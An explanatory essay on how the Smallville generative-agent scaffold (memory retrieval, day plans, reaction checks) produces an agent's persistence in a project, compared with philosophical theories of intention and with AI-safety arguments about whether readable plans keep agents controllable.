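# Day-Plan Decomposition in Generative Agents and the Source of Their Persistence

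## Generative agents and the question of what keeps them at a project

Generative agents are simulated characters whose behavior comes from a language model (a program trained to continue text) combined with stored memories, reflections and plans. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Generative Agents* and tried it out in Smallville, a small simulated town in the style of the computer game The Sims. Its twenty-five characters cook breakfast, go to work, talk about a local election and go to bed. Some also have projects, meaning activities that take many separate actions to reach an aim, such as writing a research paper or composing a piece of music.

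A character who spends a whole afternoon on one composition, and works on the same piece on another day, looks persistent in the ordinary sense of the word. A language model produced the sentences about what the character does, while an ordinary computer program determined when the model ran, what text it received and what happened to the reply. The steady work could come from either one or from the two together.

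### Smallville

Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph about each character's occupation and some of their relationships, which the program split into the character's first memories. Nearly everything after that came from gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT. At the time, only invited developers could use GPT-4 in their own programs. Each character's current action was a sentence, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal", which the program turned into movement on the map and a few emojis above the character's head. Simulating two days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

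The character Eddy Lin is 19, lives with his parents John and Mei, and studies music theory and composition at Oak Hill College. One morning he tells his father about a composition due that week for his class. He works on it from one o'clock until five. Shortly before five he takes a walk, and John, home early, asks how the piece is going. Eddy answers that walking around the garden clears his head and gives him inspiration. In his description, he wants to spend more hours on the piece "in the coming days", and each new day's agenda starts from that description. To an observer, Eddy appears to stick with his music and return to it.

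*Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), says that no coder programs the behavior of these characters, unlike that of ordinary video-game characters. This is true of the content of their behavior, since nobody scripted the walk in the garden. But people did write the program that prompts the model for an agenda every morning and then carries it out. Engineers call such a program a *scaffold*, or a harness.

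In a footnote, Park and colleagues explain that phrases about agents going places and doing things are shorthand. They compare the agents to animated Disney characters and add that the agents' behaviors "do not imply genuine agency."

### Model calls keep nothing

A *model call* is one request to the language model. The scaffold sends text and the model returns text, retaining nothing of the exchange. OpenAI's current developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless". A developer who wants a second joke to build on the first has to send the first joke with the new request. OpenAI can also store conversations on its servers so that developers don't have to resend them, but it still charges for the earlier text as input when a developer chains one reply to the next.

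Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for the Claude models, though a trial feature lets the company's servers hold a conversation until five minutes after the last request. The developer can also write Claude's earlier replies in the history, and the model continues from them.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), which proposes a framework for judging whether AI systems keep a stable identity, argues that language models treat each turn as a fresh problem and take their objectives from the latest prompt. This is a little too strong if it suggests that nothing carries over, because the model's trained parameters, and any tendencies they produce, are the same in every call. A model with a strong tendency to finish whatever a text shows half finished could look persistent across a thousand calls without a memory of any of them.

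Still, a model inclined to continue a project can do so only if its prompt mentions the project. If the two o'clock prompt doesn't mention the composition the agent was working on at one o'clock, the model can't continue it. The scaffold has to store anything that should last from one call to the next and send it again.

### The memory stream

In Smallville the store is the *memory stream*, a time-stamped list of sentences that the scaffold keeps for each character. Many entries are observations, such as that Isabella is setting out the pastries or that the refrigerator is empty. Plans go into the same list. The list soon outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, and Park and colleagues add that the full list can distract the model anyway. Summarizing everything doesn't work well either. When the model is given a summary of all Isabella's experiences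 and she is asked what she is passionate about, she gives a vague answer about events and cleanliness in a cafe. When it is given a few well-chosen memories instead, she talks about making people feel welcome and mentions her Valentine's Day party.

So the scaffold selects. It scores the entries against the situation at hand and sends the top-ranked ones that fit:

score = α_recency · recency + α_importance · importance + α_relevance · relevance

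Park and colleagues set all three weights (the alphas) to 1. The terms work as follows.

- Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the scaffold last retrieved the entry. After *h* hours it stands at 0.995^*h*, which is about 0.89 after one day and 0.79 after two.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The scaffold gets it by asking the model, when the entry is new, how poignant the memory is likely to be. Cleaning up a room gets a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8.
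- Relevance compares the entry with a query describing the current situation. The model converts both texts into embedding vectors (long lists of numbers that represent meaning), and relevance is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher the closer the two texts are in meaning.

Before adding the terms, the scaffold rescales each one so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The raw recency score falls only from 1 to 0.79 over two days, but after rescaling, the stalest entry scores 0 and the freshest scores 1.

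The formula measures recency from an entry's last retrieval rather than from the event itself. Each time the scaffold retrieves an entry about Eddy's composition, that entry counts as recent again, so the scaffold is more likely to retrieve it for the next call. This helps a project stay in the prompts once it has appeared there.

The memory stream also holds *reflections*. The scaffold produces them whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day. It prompts the model to generate questions about the latest 100 entries, then to draw conclusions from the memories relevant to those questions. The conclusions, such as that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification, go back into the stream, and the scaffold can include them in later calls like any other memory.

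### Three lunches

Park and colleagues thought that a character also needed a plan. They write, "Optimizing for believability in the moment sacrifices believability over time." Their example is Klaus, a student writing a research paper. If the scaffold sends the model only Klaus's background and the time of day and asks what he ought to do now, he eats lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30, and again at 1:00. Each answer is sensible for the time of day, but the sequence is absurd.

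Their remedy is a *day plan*, an agenda that the model drafts once. The scaffold then breaks it into smaller steps and follows them. With this plan, Klaus has lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon, works on his paper in the library at one and takes a walk in the park at three.

The example is an illustration, with no count of how often the three lunches happened. As Park and colleagues describe the prompt, it includes Klaus's background and the time, but not the fact that he has eaten. A person with no memory of the past hour might well order lunch three times too. An agenda would prevent the repeated lunches, but so might a note reading "you have had lunch", and the example doesn't show which one Klaus needed.

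It also comes from one old model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about running agents on long tasks, argues that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers built resets into the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this, and the resets were unnecessary. A day plan likewise encodes an assumption about gpt-3.5-turbo that may or may not hold for newer models.

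### Imposed, carried and model persistence

Persistence in a project means continuing it over many steps and resuming it after any interruptions. The same persistent behavior can have different causes, so it helps to name them.

*Imposed persistence* results when the scaffold executes a stored plan by default. Similarly, a washing machine goes from wash to rinse to spin without any check on whether to continue, and stops early only if something intervenes. An agent with "one to five: composition" in its stored plan goes on composing until five unless some event prompts a change, even if the model would have chosen to do something else at half past two, given a free choice.

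*Carried persistence* occurs when the text sent to the model names the project or its next steps. Similarly, a substitute teacher who finds a note saying that the class is halfway through chapter six carries on with that chapter. The teacher could do something else, but would not have thought to teach chapter six without the note.

*Model persistence* occurs when a model has no plan and is free to choose at each step, but keeps choosing to work on the project based on the record of what it has done. An everyday example is a person who has left a jigsaw puzzle half finished. Nobody has scheduled time for it, and the person could watch television after supper, but most evenings they add another forty pieces.

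Eddy's afternoon has at least two of these causes at once. The stored plan sets aside one to five for the composition, and the scaffold follows the plan. The planning call also includes a description of Eddy as working on a composition project for his college class and wanting more time for it, so composing is an expected part of the plan. Observation alone can't show whether any persistence also comes from the model. Testing for that requires altering the scaffold, either by dropping the plan or by removing the project from the description, and checking whether Eddy still composes.

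The border between carried and model persistence is not perfectly sharp, because even a bare record that Eddy wrote eight bars before lunch mentions the piece. The distinction depends on whether the text states an aim or a next step, or only what has already happened. Reflections are harder to classify. The model wrote the sentence about Klaus's dedication to his research, but the scaffold stored it and supplies it to later calls as a fact about who Klaus is, so the persistence that follows is carried.

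### Why the location matters for AI safety

Writers on AI safety often treat persistence as one of the traits that distinguish an agent from a tool. Eric Drexler recalls in *Role Architectures* (2023) that for decades people expected highly capable AI to have a persistent existence and persistent goals. Language models don't fit that expectation, because the characters they simulate are transient by default, although Drexler notes that adding long-term memory easily removes this limit. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One of their measures to keep agency from emerging is "no persistent internal or external recurrence", where recurrence means feeding a system's earlier states or outputs back into it. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and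 Joseph (2025) treat goal persistence, the continued pursuit of a goal despite obstacles, as one of three dimensions of agency that regulators could measure and cap.

If persistence matters this much, it also matters which part of the system produces it. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) uses Smallville as its main example of a safer kind of AI. The agent's goals and plans are stored in files of plain sentences, so people can read what it is going to do, edit it, or stop the program that acts on it. None of this is easy when a goal is encoded in a neural network's parameters. In one demonstration of how directly the text steers behavior, a user addressed the character John Lin as his "inner voice" and told him that he was going to run against Sam Moore in the election. John decided to run and told his wife and son. Goldstein and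 Kirk-Giannini think such designs should lower estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control over AI by roughly a factor of ten. They based that figure on their own judgment of several probabilities, not on an experiment.

The argument works only to the extent that the persistence is in the files. It applies best to imposed persistence, because deleting the plan removes the cause. It applies fairly well to carried persistence, provided someone finds every sentence that names the project, including those in the reflections. It is much weaker for model persistence, because the model would pick the project up again from the record of past actions. If harnesses lose parts as models improve, as Anthropic's engineers found with their resets, persistence may gradually move from files that people can read into the model, where they can't read it.

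Boddy and Joseph's proposal has the opposite problem. They define agency as a property of the whole system but would measure it with probes of the model's internal activations. They have not yet tested this approach. Such a probe could detect very little goal persistence in a model whose scaffold keeps it at one task for a week.

Persistence that comes from a scaffold can still be harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that memory and scheduled execution can extend an activity well beyond the first interaction, and that its effects can accumulate even if nothing in the system desires self-preservation. The paper also warns against judging danger by duration, since a long-running process may be tightly constrained and one brief action can have lasting consequences.

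Some would reject the choice between model and scaffold. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that the proper unit of analysis is the configured system: the model, the harness, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the work. They also distinguish several kinds of persistence that people often conflate, including conversation context, a task record that allows work to resume, and lasting authority to act. This is a fair warning against crediting the model with whatever the whole system does. But anyone who wants to stop an agent, or keep one going, still has to change a particular part of the system, and editing the plan file won't change a tendency of the model.

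## The planning loop, step by step

The *planning loop* is the part of the Smallville program that keeps Eddy at his composition. It has the model draft a day plan, splits the plan into shorter actions, carries them out, and has the model rewrite the rest of the day when Eddy reacts to something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists building prompts, processing answers and keeping track of state among a harness's jobs, and the planning loop does all three for Eddy's day.

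### The loop in outline

In the pseudocode below, MODEL(...) stands for one model call, and the brackets hold the text that the scaffold sends.

```
every morning:
    agenda = MODEL(character summary + summary of yesterday
                   + "plan today in broad strokes: 1)")
    save agenda in the memory stream            # 5 to 8 items

shortly before an agenda item begins:
    hours = MODEL(split the item into hour-long actions)
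    steps = MODEL(split the hour into 5-15 minute actions)
    add hours and steps to the schedule

at every time step:
    save what the character perceives in the memory stream
    answer = MODEL(character summary + time + status + observation
                   + related memories + "should the character react?")
    if no:
        carry out whatever the schedule lists for this time
    if yes:
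        plan = MODEL(rewrite the plan from this moment on)
        if the reaction involves another character:
            dialogue = MODEL(next line), for each speaker in turn
```

Everything outside the MODEL brackets is ordinary code, apart from smaller model calls such as those that summarize memories or choose a location. *Affordable Generative Agents*, a 2024 study that ran on the same framework, divides the program into five modules: Perceive, Plan, Retrieve, Reflect and Act. Reflections have no separate line in the loop and enter it only as memories that the scaffold retrieves.

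Park and colleagues expected plans to change, so they had the scaffold draft only the day's broad items in advance and split each one just before it was due to start.

A plan entry has a location, a starting time and a duration. One of Klaus's entries has him reading and taking notes for his research paper at the desk in his dorm room for 180 minutes, starting at nine o'clock. The scaffold can use these fields to send him to the desk and to start and stop the activity, without calling the model again to decide what he should do. The entry has no field for whether he has finished the reading.

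### The morning agenda

For the first planning call of the day, the scaffold sends a description of the character, a summary of the day before and the beginning of a numbered list for the model to complete. Park and colleagues print this prompt for Eddy on February 13. Some of its phrases already name the composition:

| Text in Eddy's prompt | Does it name the composition? |
|---|---|
| Name, age, and the traits friendly, outgoing and hospitable | No |
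| Student of music theory and composition who loves exploring musical styles | No, only the subject he studies |
| "working on a composition project for his college class" | Yes |
| Taking classes to learn more about music theory | No |
| "excited about the new composition he is working on" | Yes |
| "wants to dedicate more hours in the day to work on it" | Yes, with a wish for more time |
| Yesterday's activities, from waking up at 7:00 to getting ready for bed around 10:00 | Not in the first and last items, the only ones printed |
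| Today's date and the start of the list | No |

The prompt thus mentions the composition three times before the model returns any of the plan, and the third mention is close to a scheduling request. The model returns a list that begins with waking up at 8:00 and classes from 10:00. The fifth item is "work on his new music composition from 1:00 pm to 5:00 pm", followed by dinner at 5:30, then school assignments and bed by 11:00. The prompt gives no hours for composing, so the model itself chose the afternoon and set aside four hours.

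The scaffold assembles the character's description at regular intervals and reuses it in many prompts. For each new version, it searches the character's memories with three phrases, about his core characteristics, his current daily occupation and his feeling about his recent progress in life. The model summarizes the results of each search, and the scaffold puts the character's name, age and traits before these summaries.

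In the printed example of the first search, one retrieved memory mentions Eddy's new composition, but the model's summary describes only his studies and his love of musical styles. The sentences about the composition therefore probably come from the other two searches. If so, the model wrote Eddy's wish for more hours when the scaffold prompted it about his progress, unless Park and colleagues had already put the wish in his opening paragraph. Either way, the scaffold now sends the wish back to the model as a fact about Eddy.

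The tutorial *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren et al., 2025) includes a similar prompt for Isabella on Valentine's Day. The prompt supplies the first entry in the list, waking up at 6:00, and the model continues from the second. Isabella's "current state" describes her as excited about the party and confident that it will be a great success. In the resulting plan, she reviews the final details at seven in the morning and reflects on the event's success at eleven at night, although the event hadn't happened when the plan was made.

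Accounts of the prompt's contents differ slightly. In the Stanford lecture *Architecting Generative Agents*, Park (2024) describes the prompt as a summary of the agent plus the agent's current status, without mentioning the previous day. The difference hardly matters for Eddy, because his description already includes the composition.

### From four hours to a granola bar

Park and colleagues split the agenda into shorter actions because they thought broad items would make characters unrealistic and uninteresting. They give the example of an artist who paints at a pharmacy counter for four hours without moving. In a better plan, the artist works in a home studio and has time to gather materials, mix paint, take breaks and clean up.

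The first split turns Eddy's four-hour item into hour-long actions. At 1:00 he brainstorms ideas for the composition. At 4:00 he takes a quick break to recharge his creative energy before reviewing and polishing the piece. The second split turns each hour into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. At 4:00 he has a light snack, such as fruit, a granola bar or some nuts. At 4:05 he takes a short walk around his workspace, and at 4:50 he spends a few minutes cleaning it up.

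The agenda item and both of the hourly actions that Park and colleagues print mention the composition, but none of the three printed short actions does. If the scaffold sent the model only the sentence "Eddy is eating a granola bar" and requested a next action, nothing in that sentence would lead back to music. The scaffold instead looks up the next entry in the schedule, and the higher levels of the plan still contain the aim when the short actions don't mention it.

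A four-hour item split into actions of 5 to 15 minutes has between 16 and 48 entries. The model scheduled Eddy's afternoon of composition only once, and the later splits filled it in, though an observer watching every action might conclude that he recommitted to it dozens of times.

Park and colleagues don't print the prompts for the two splits. *Survival Games*, a 2025 study in which language-model characters compete for scarce resources, does print a prompt for dividing a task into five-minute pieces. The prompt includes a worked example about a kindergarten teacher named Kelly Bronson, with her background, current activity and plans for the day. Kelly reviews the curriculum standards, brainstorms, writes the lesson plan, prepares materials, takes a break, reviews and corrects the plan, prints it and puts it in her bag. Every piece except the break serves the lesson plan. With an example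 like this in the prompt, the model is likely to break the task into steps and very unlikely to return a different task.

The splits also give an impression of progress, because Eddy brainstorms at one and polishes at four. But Park and colleagues describe no file in which the music accumulates, and no measure of how much of it exists. The polishing comes at four because it was scheduled then, and the entry would be the same if Eddy had spent the first hour staring out of the window.

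When an action begins, further model calls determine where it takes place and how it affects objects, without changing the action itself. To choose where Eddy takes his walk, the scaffold sends the model his description, his current position at his bedroom desk, and the areas he knows, including Hobbs Cafe, Johnson Park and the pub. It also tells the model to prefer the current area if the activity is possible there. The model picks the Lin family's house. The scaffold repeats the procedure inside the house until it reaches the garden, and an ordinary path-finding algorithm moves Eddy there. When a character uses an object, another call determines what happens to the object. For example, the coffee machine in Hobbs Cafe goes from "off" to "brewing coffee" when Isabella makes an espresso.

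*Humanoid Agents* (2023) uses the same scheme with 15-minute steps. The right step length depends on the simulation, and Park and colleagues note that developers can adjust it.

### John comes home early

At each time step, the game server sends everything within a character's preset visual range to that character's memory. The scaffold stores these observations and then runs a *reaction check*, a model call to determine whether the character should respond to them or continue with its plan. Many observations don't change the plan. For example, a character who is painting may observe the easel and keep painting. But when a user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes her breakfast again.

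Park and colleagues' most detailed example takes place at 4:56 pm, when Eddy's father John is home early from the pharmacy.

1. The scaffold stores the observation that John saw Eddy taking a short walk around his workplace.
2. It searches John's memories with two queries, one about his relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing. The model summarizes the results: Eddy is John's son, has been working on a composition for his class, and likes to walk around the garden when thinking about music or listening to it.
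3. The scaffold sends the model a description of John, the time, his status, the observation and this summary. The prompt ends by asking whether John should react and, if so, how.
4. The model suggests that John could ask Eddy about his composition.
5. The scaffold has the model rewrite John's plan from 4:56 on and starts a dialogue.

John's interest in the music comes from his memories, which mention the composition. The summary repeats this detail, and the model includes it in its suggestion. To get John's opening line, the scaffold sends the model most of the same text again, adds that John is asking Eddy about the project, and prompts it for what he would say.

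The scaffold treats John's opening line as an event for Eddy, who could in principle ignore it and walk on. It retrieves what Eddy remembers about his father, including that John knows about the composition, and sends this to the language model with the conversation so far. The two take turns this way until one ends the conversation. Hu and colleagues describe the memory store as keeping conversations in their own category, so an interruption about the composition adds another record of it that the scaffold can retrieve later.

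The published times don't quite match. Eddy's schedule has the walk at 4:05 and the cleaning at 4:50, but John sees him walking at 4:56. The printed schedule is an excerpt, so the full one may have included a second walk. Alternatively, an earlier reaction may have shifted Eddy's afternoon schedule.

### Continuing is the default

The wording of the reaction check greatly affects what counts as persistence. When Klaus ate three lunches, the prompt left his next action entirely open. In John's case, the model has to decide whether he should depart from what he is doing. If it answers no, the scaffold carries out the next entry in his plan, and the model never has to come up with a reason for continuing.

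The printed prompt for John also leaves out his plan, including what he was going to do at five o'clock. It contains his description, his status and what he has seen. The model can judge from this whether a father would talk to his son in the garden, but it can't compare that conversation with what John had planned to do instead.

To illustrate how much the default contributes, suppose that a model chooses freely every 15 minutes and picks composing nine times out of ten, independently each time. The chance of four unbroken hours is 0.9^16, or about 19 percent. If it chooses every five minutes, the chance is 0.9^48, which is below 1 percent. Such a model might stop composing and later return to it, which would still be persistence of a kind, but it would seldom produce Eddy's unbroken afternoon. A scaffold that follows the schedule unless something happens can produce that afternoon with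 the same model.

The default still depends on the model in one respect. A model that answered yes to every easel would break up every afternoon, so the loop works only if the model can tell a reason to react from a piece of furniture. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, adapted the Smallville program for a study of disease and social behavior, and they had trouble with this step. The original program decided whether to start a conversation from a single true-or-false answer by the model, and small changes in the prompt affected that answer too much. They replaced it with a score from 0 to 10, which their program turned into a probability:

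p = 0.1 × score

A score of 7 leads to a conversation seven times out of ten. In a run of this version with GPT-4.1-mini, characters who met, and who satisfied conditions such as not having talked recently, started a conversation in about 62 percent of cases on the first simulated day. The town of twenty-five had about 110 two-person conversations that day, or roughly nine per character. The default therefore applies mostly when no other character is in view, since a neighbor in view interrupts more often than not.

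Choi and colleagues also found that some behavior came from hard-coded options, which the published description of the loop doesn't mention. The model often made mistakes in its replies, and the program then fell back on one of these options, such as visiting the park. A character might therefore have gone to the park without any plan or reflection behind it. They largely prevented this by forcing the model to reply in a fixed format.

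The reaction check also has no branch for a finished project. In Smallville, the composing stops at five because the plan entry ends then. *CityReal* (2026), a city-life simulation that also splits the day recursively, has a component that determines whether to continue, revise, complete or replace the current intention.

### After an interruption

Eddy loses at most four minutes of composing to John's question. If John had come home at two o'clock, Eddy would still have had three hours of composing scheduled, and whether he went back to it would have depended on the rewritten plan.

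Park and colleagues have the model regenerate the plan from the time of the reaction. They mention that a possible improvement would be to change only the parts that strictly need adjustment. In their version, a chat at 4:56 can therefore change not only the next few minutes but also the plans for dinner and school assignments. In the lecture, Park describes this step more mildly, saying that agents edit their schedules when they need to react.

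The reaction changes the cause of Eddy's persistence. Until two o'clock, he composes because the scaffold is following a stored schedule, so the persistence is imposed. After the reaction, the model writes a new schedule from whatever text the scaffold provides. Park and colleagues don't print the prompt for this step. If it contains the old afternoon schedule, the model can copy the remaining hours. If it contains only Eddy's description, it still includes the facts that he is working on a composition and wants more time for it. In both cases the text names the project, so his return to it is carried persistence.

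Such moments may be common. In Choi and colleagues' version, nine conversations over a fifteen-hour day would average about one every hour and forty minutes. If each led to a rewrite, as the original design prescribes, a four-hour block of composing would usually have to last through two rewrites. The schedule would then explain what the agent does between conversations, while the text in the prompts would explain why it keeps to the same subject from one stretch to the next.

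### From one day to the next

Eddy's schedule ends when he goes to bed, so it can't make him compose the next day. The scaffold then starts again with a new agenda, which can include his composition project for several reasons.

Eddy's description is the most direct source of his persistence. The searches behind it retrieve memories of his current occupation and recent progress, and after an afternoon of composing he has many recent memories of both. The model summarizes these memories, and the summary goes into the morning prompt. The model then schedules more composing, which creates more memories. This loop can continue without a new decision. It could continue even after Eddy had handed in the piece, unless the searches retrieved a memory of handing it in and the summary changed.

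The summary of the previous day can also help a project persist. In the printed prompt, it is a numbered list of activities with times, in the same format as the agenda. If yesterday's list includes work on the piece, a model trained to continue text may repeat it in the new plan. An old plan to compose also stays in the memory stream, where the scaffold can retrieve it, so it can affect behavior after its scheduled hours have passed.

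The program Choi and colleagues ran makes this handover explicit. At the end of the first day, it sends the model the character's current status, a note on thoughts and emotions, and a note of plans for tomorrow. The model uses these to write a new status for the next day and may add, remove or adjust scheduled activities. The prompt also instructs the model not to assume that tomorrow's actions have already happened, a mistake that would end a project early by treating it as done.

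An experiment by Choi and colleagues incidentally tests how well a project persists from one day to the next. Isabella's Valentine's Day party was due on the second day. At 11:59 pm on the first day, the researchers split each simulation into two copies with identical histories. In one copy the characters read a newspaper article about a swine flu outbreak before planning the next day, and in the other they read nothing. The researchers did this three times.

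In the three runs without the article, the party took place every time, with eight, six and eight guests. When the article was included, the party took place only in the first run, with one guest. There was no party in the second run, and in the third Isabella postponed it and told the one character who showed up. Choi and colleagues also tried an article about type 2 diabetes in the first run, and seven guests came, so reading bad news about health was not enough to keep guests away.

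Both copies had the same model and the same memories of the first day, including whatever Isabella had done for the party. Adding a few paragraphs of text between one day plan and the next stopped the party in two runs out of three. An outbreak is a good reason to cancel a party, and the prompt explicitly invited the model to consider how the news would affect the characters' activities, so the result doesn't mean that Isabella would have cancelled over something trivial. It does show that the party was vulnerable overnight, when the day's schedule had ended and the plan for the party existed only in text that the model was about to rewrite.

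## What theories of intention say about plans and persistence

A person who decides on Thursday to give a party on Saturday normally wakes up on Friday still intending to give it, without having to decide again. Nothing guaranteed that Isabella's plan for a Valentine's Day party would last overnight in this way, because the model wrote each new day plan from whatever text the scaffold sent. Philosophers and computer scientists studied this stability decades before generative agents existed. Their theories describe what a plan has to do to count as an intention, and the planning loop does only part of it.

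### Bratman's account of plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans that organize a person's activities over time. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses this theory to outline a design for artificial agents. The paper starts from the fact that thinking takes time. If an agent recalculated its best action at every moment, the world would often change before it finished. A plan saves much of this work. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can think about how to get there, rule out options that would make them miss it, and assume in their other planning that they will be there.

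Park's team gave characters plans for a different reason, to make their behavior believable over a whole day. The resulting loop still resembles Bratman's account in several ways.

In Bratman's theory, plans are *partial*. A person may decide to pick up a book at the bookstore without yet deciding which route to take or which credit card to use. Eddy's agenda is partial in the same way, since "one to five: composition" leaves open what he will do at 4:05. Older planning programs also produced partial plans, but only as steps toward a complete plan. Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent start acting while its plan is still partial, and the planning loop does this.

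The agent fills in the plan later, with as much detail as it believes it needs to succeed. For example, someone who decides to read a certain book today must then work out how to get a copy, perhaps from the library or a store. In Smallville, the clock triggers this, and the steps last 5 to 15 minutes whether or not the task needs that much detail. No part of the loop checks that the steps will achieve the aim.

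Plans also *resist reconsideration*. An agent that constantly reconsidered its plans would not save any effort by making them. The loop has a similar effect because it continues the current plan by default.

The two designs differ most in how plans *filter options*. In the 1988 design, a quick check compares each new option with the existing plan and normally discards any that conflict with it. A *filter override* lists conditions serious enough to reopen the plan. Only options that pass the check or trigger the override reach the slow process of weighing alternatives. Smallville has no such quick check, and its reaction check can't compare an option with the plan because the printed prompt leaves the plan out.

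### When to reconsider

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out with a new picture tube to replace the one in a faulty display. In one scenario, she finds that turning up the contrast would fix the display, so she reconsiders and saves an expensive part. In another, she finds that the old tube can be repaired, compares repair with replacement at length, and chooses repair, which is slightly better. The comparison took so long that she would have done better to replace the tube and go on to her next job.

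They call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and *bold* when it carries on regardless. Either response can be a mistake. A designer who makes Rosie less likely to waste time comparing options also makes her more likely to miss a cheap fix, and no setting removes both risks.

How long an agent should stick with a plan before reconsidering it depends on how quickly its surroundings change. Kinny and Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes before they disappear. Their boldest agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while their most cautious ones reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious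 agents did better when it changed quickly, because they gave up on vanished holes sooner and noticed new ones.

By this standard, Smallville's agents are cautious in how often they check for a reason to react and fairly bold in what they do afterwards. This design is reasonable in a quiet town, but it means that an agent can spend a long afternoon composing partly because little happens to interrupt it. The same agent would look much less persistent if someone knocked on its door every ten minutes.

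Kinny and Georgeff judged boldness only by its results. In a later paper on the stability of intentions, Bratman conjectures that this standard may suit designing an AI planner, but he defends a more restricted approach for reflective people. A policy's high score in Tileworld therefore doesn't show when it is rational for a person to reconsider.

### Goals that end when the work is done

Bratman's account explains why plans should be stable but leaves open exactly when an agent may abandon one. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave a formal answer. They built intention out of simpler concepts, the main one being the *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* when both of these hold:

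1. The agent has the goal that *p* will eventually be true, and believes that *p* is not true now.
2. The agent will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

If *p* is "the composition is finished", neither condition for dropping the goal affects Eddy's schedule, because he stops composing when the clock reaches five. In *Cohen and Levesque*, a summary of the theory, Wooldridge (1994) lists seven properties that an account of intention should satisfy. One is that agents keep track of whether they have succeeded and tend to try again after failing. Eddy's plan entries do not record whether he succeeded.

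When Isabella cancelled her party after reading about swine flu, it had not yet taken place and was still possible. Under the strict definition, she therefore had no persistent goal of holding it. But a person who cancels a party during an outbreak may still have really intended to hold it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) describes a looser requirement, which also lets an agent give up an intention when the original reason for it is gone. By that standard, Isabella's cancellation may be sensible, and an experiment that counts every abandoned project as a failure of persistence would misclassify it.

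Creel also reports the computer scientist Munindar Singh's criticism that an agent under the 1990 theory can't intend the same action twice in a row, because it must believe that its goal is not yet true. This rule would have prevented Klaus's second and third lunches, but it would also stop a pianist from intending to repeat a difficult passage. Singh also objected to a theorem that persistent goals eventually come about under certain conditions. As Creel explains the objection, the goals would come about even if the agent never tried to achieve them. Creel's revised theory adds expectations about what the agent will achieve.

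### A program to execute or directions to interpret

All these theories assume that plans have an important role in action. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, thought that AI researchers had exaggerated that role. They distinguished two ways of using a plan. On the *plan-as-program* view, a clever planner writes out the steps and a simple mechanism performs them, returning control to the planner if it gets into trouble. On the *plan-as-communication* view, a plan is like directions from another person. The reader has to interpret them in the present situation and may have good reasons to depart from them.

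Agre tried this with the route from his Boston apartment to a subway station about three blocks away. Three people who didn't know the area found the station with one sentence of directions. The sentence mentioned crossing Essex Street, which had no sign near the crossing, and left out a detour around a fence, so the walkers used common sense to fill in the rest. Agre and Chapman also videotaped people playing arcade games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other often didn't turn at once, for instance because they first had to reach a doorway or kill a monster waiting on the right, and neither player regarded the delay as disobedience.

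The Smallville loop uses plans both as communication and as programs. The model interprets "work on his new music composition" when it splits the afternoon into brainstorming and polishing. The scaffold then executes the short entries like a program. Eddy walks at 4:05 because the schedule lists a walk at that time. Imposed persistence corresponds to the plan-as-program view, and carried persistence to the plan-as-communication view.

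Agre and Chapman suggest that using one's own plan is much like following someone else's. This is almost literally true of a language model, because the call that reads a plan has no memory of the call that wrote it. The text therefore has to work as directions for a newcomer. The two calls share the same trained parameters, which supply much of the kind of common understanding that Agre had with his walkers. A different model might interpret the same sentence differently.

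Their program Pengi used no plans to play Pengo, a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Suppose no cube lines up with a bee, but one would if the penguin kicked it to the right. A planning system could write four steps: go to the left side of the cube, kick it, go to its top side, and kick it again. Pengi might make the same moves. The planning system would make the last kick because it had reached step four, whereas Pengi would make it because its visual system detected that the cube now lined up with the bee.

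The cube's position partly took the place of a stored plan. Eddy can rely on his surroundings much less, because the simulation has no musical score containing the bars he wrote yesterday, to which he could add the next one.

Chapman later wrote in *AI Magazine* that plans are neither necessary nor necessarily useful in activity. He was answering Matthew Ginsberg's argument that universal plans, a related approach that specifies a response for each possible situation, would become infeasibly large. Ginsberg had extended this analysis to Pengi. Chapman and Agre had never claimed that plans were useless, and they expected Pengi to need plans in a harder game. Pengi does show that an agent can pursue a goal over several steps without a plan, so such behavior alone doesn't establish that an agent has one.

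### Whose persistence is it?

One answer is that the loop merely supports a model that has no aims. The model retains nothing between calls, so none of Eddy's aims can survive inside it from one o'clock to two. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) raises the broader skeptical question of whether a mere artifact could ever act of its own accord. If it couldn't, that would be equally true whether the afternoon was scheduled or the model chose it step by step, so this skepticism can't help identify which part of the system produces the behavior.

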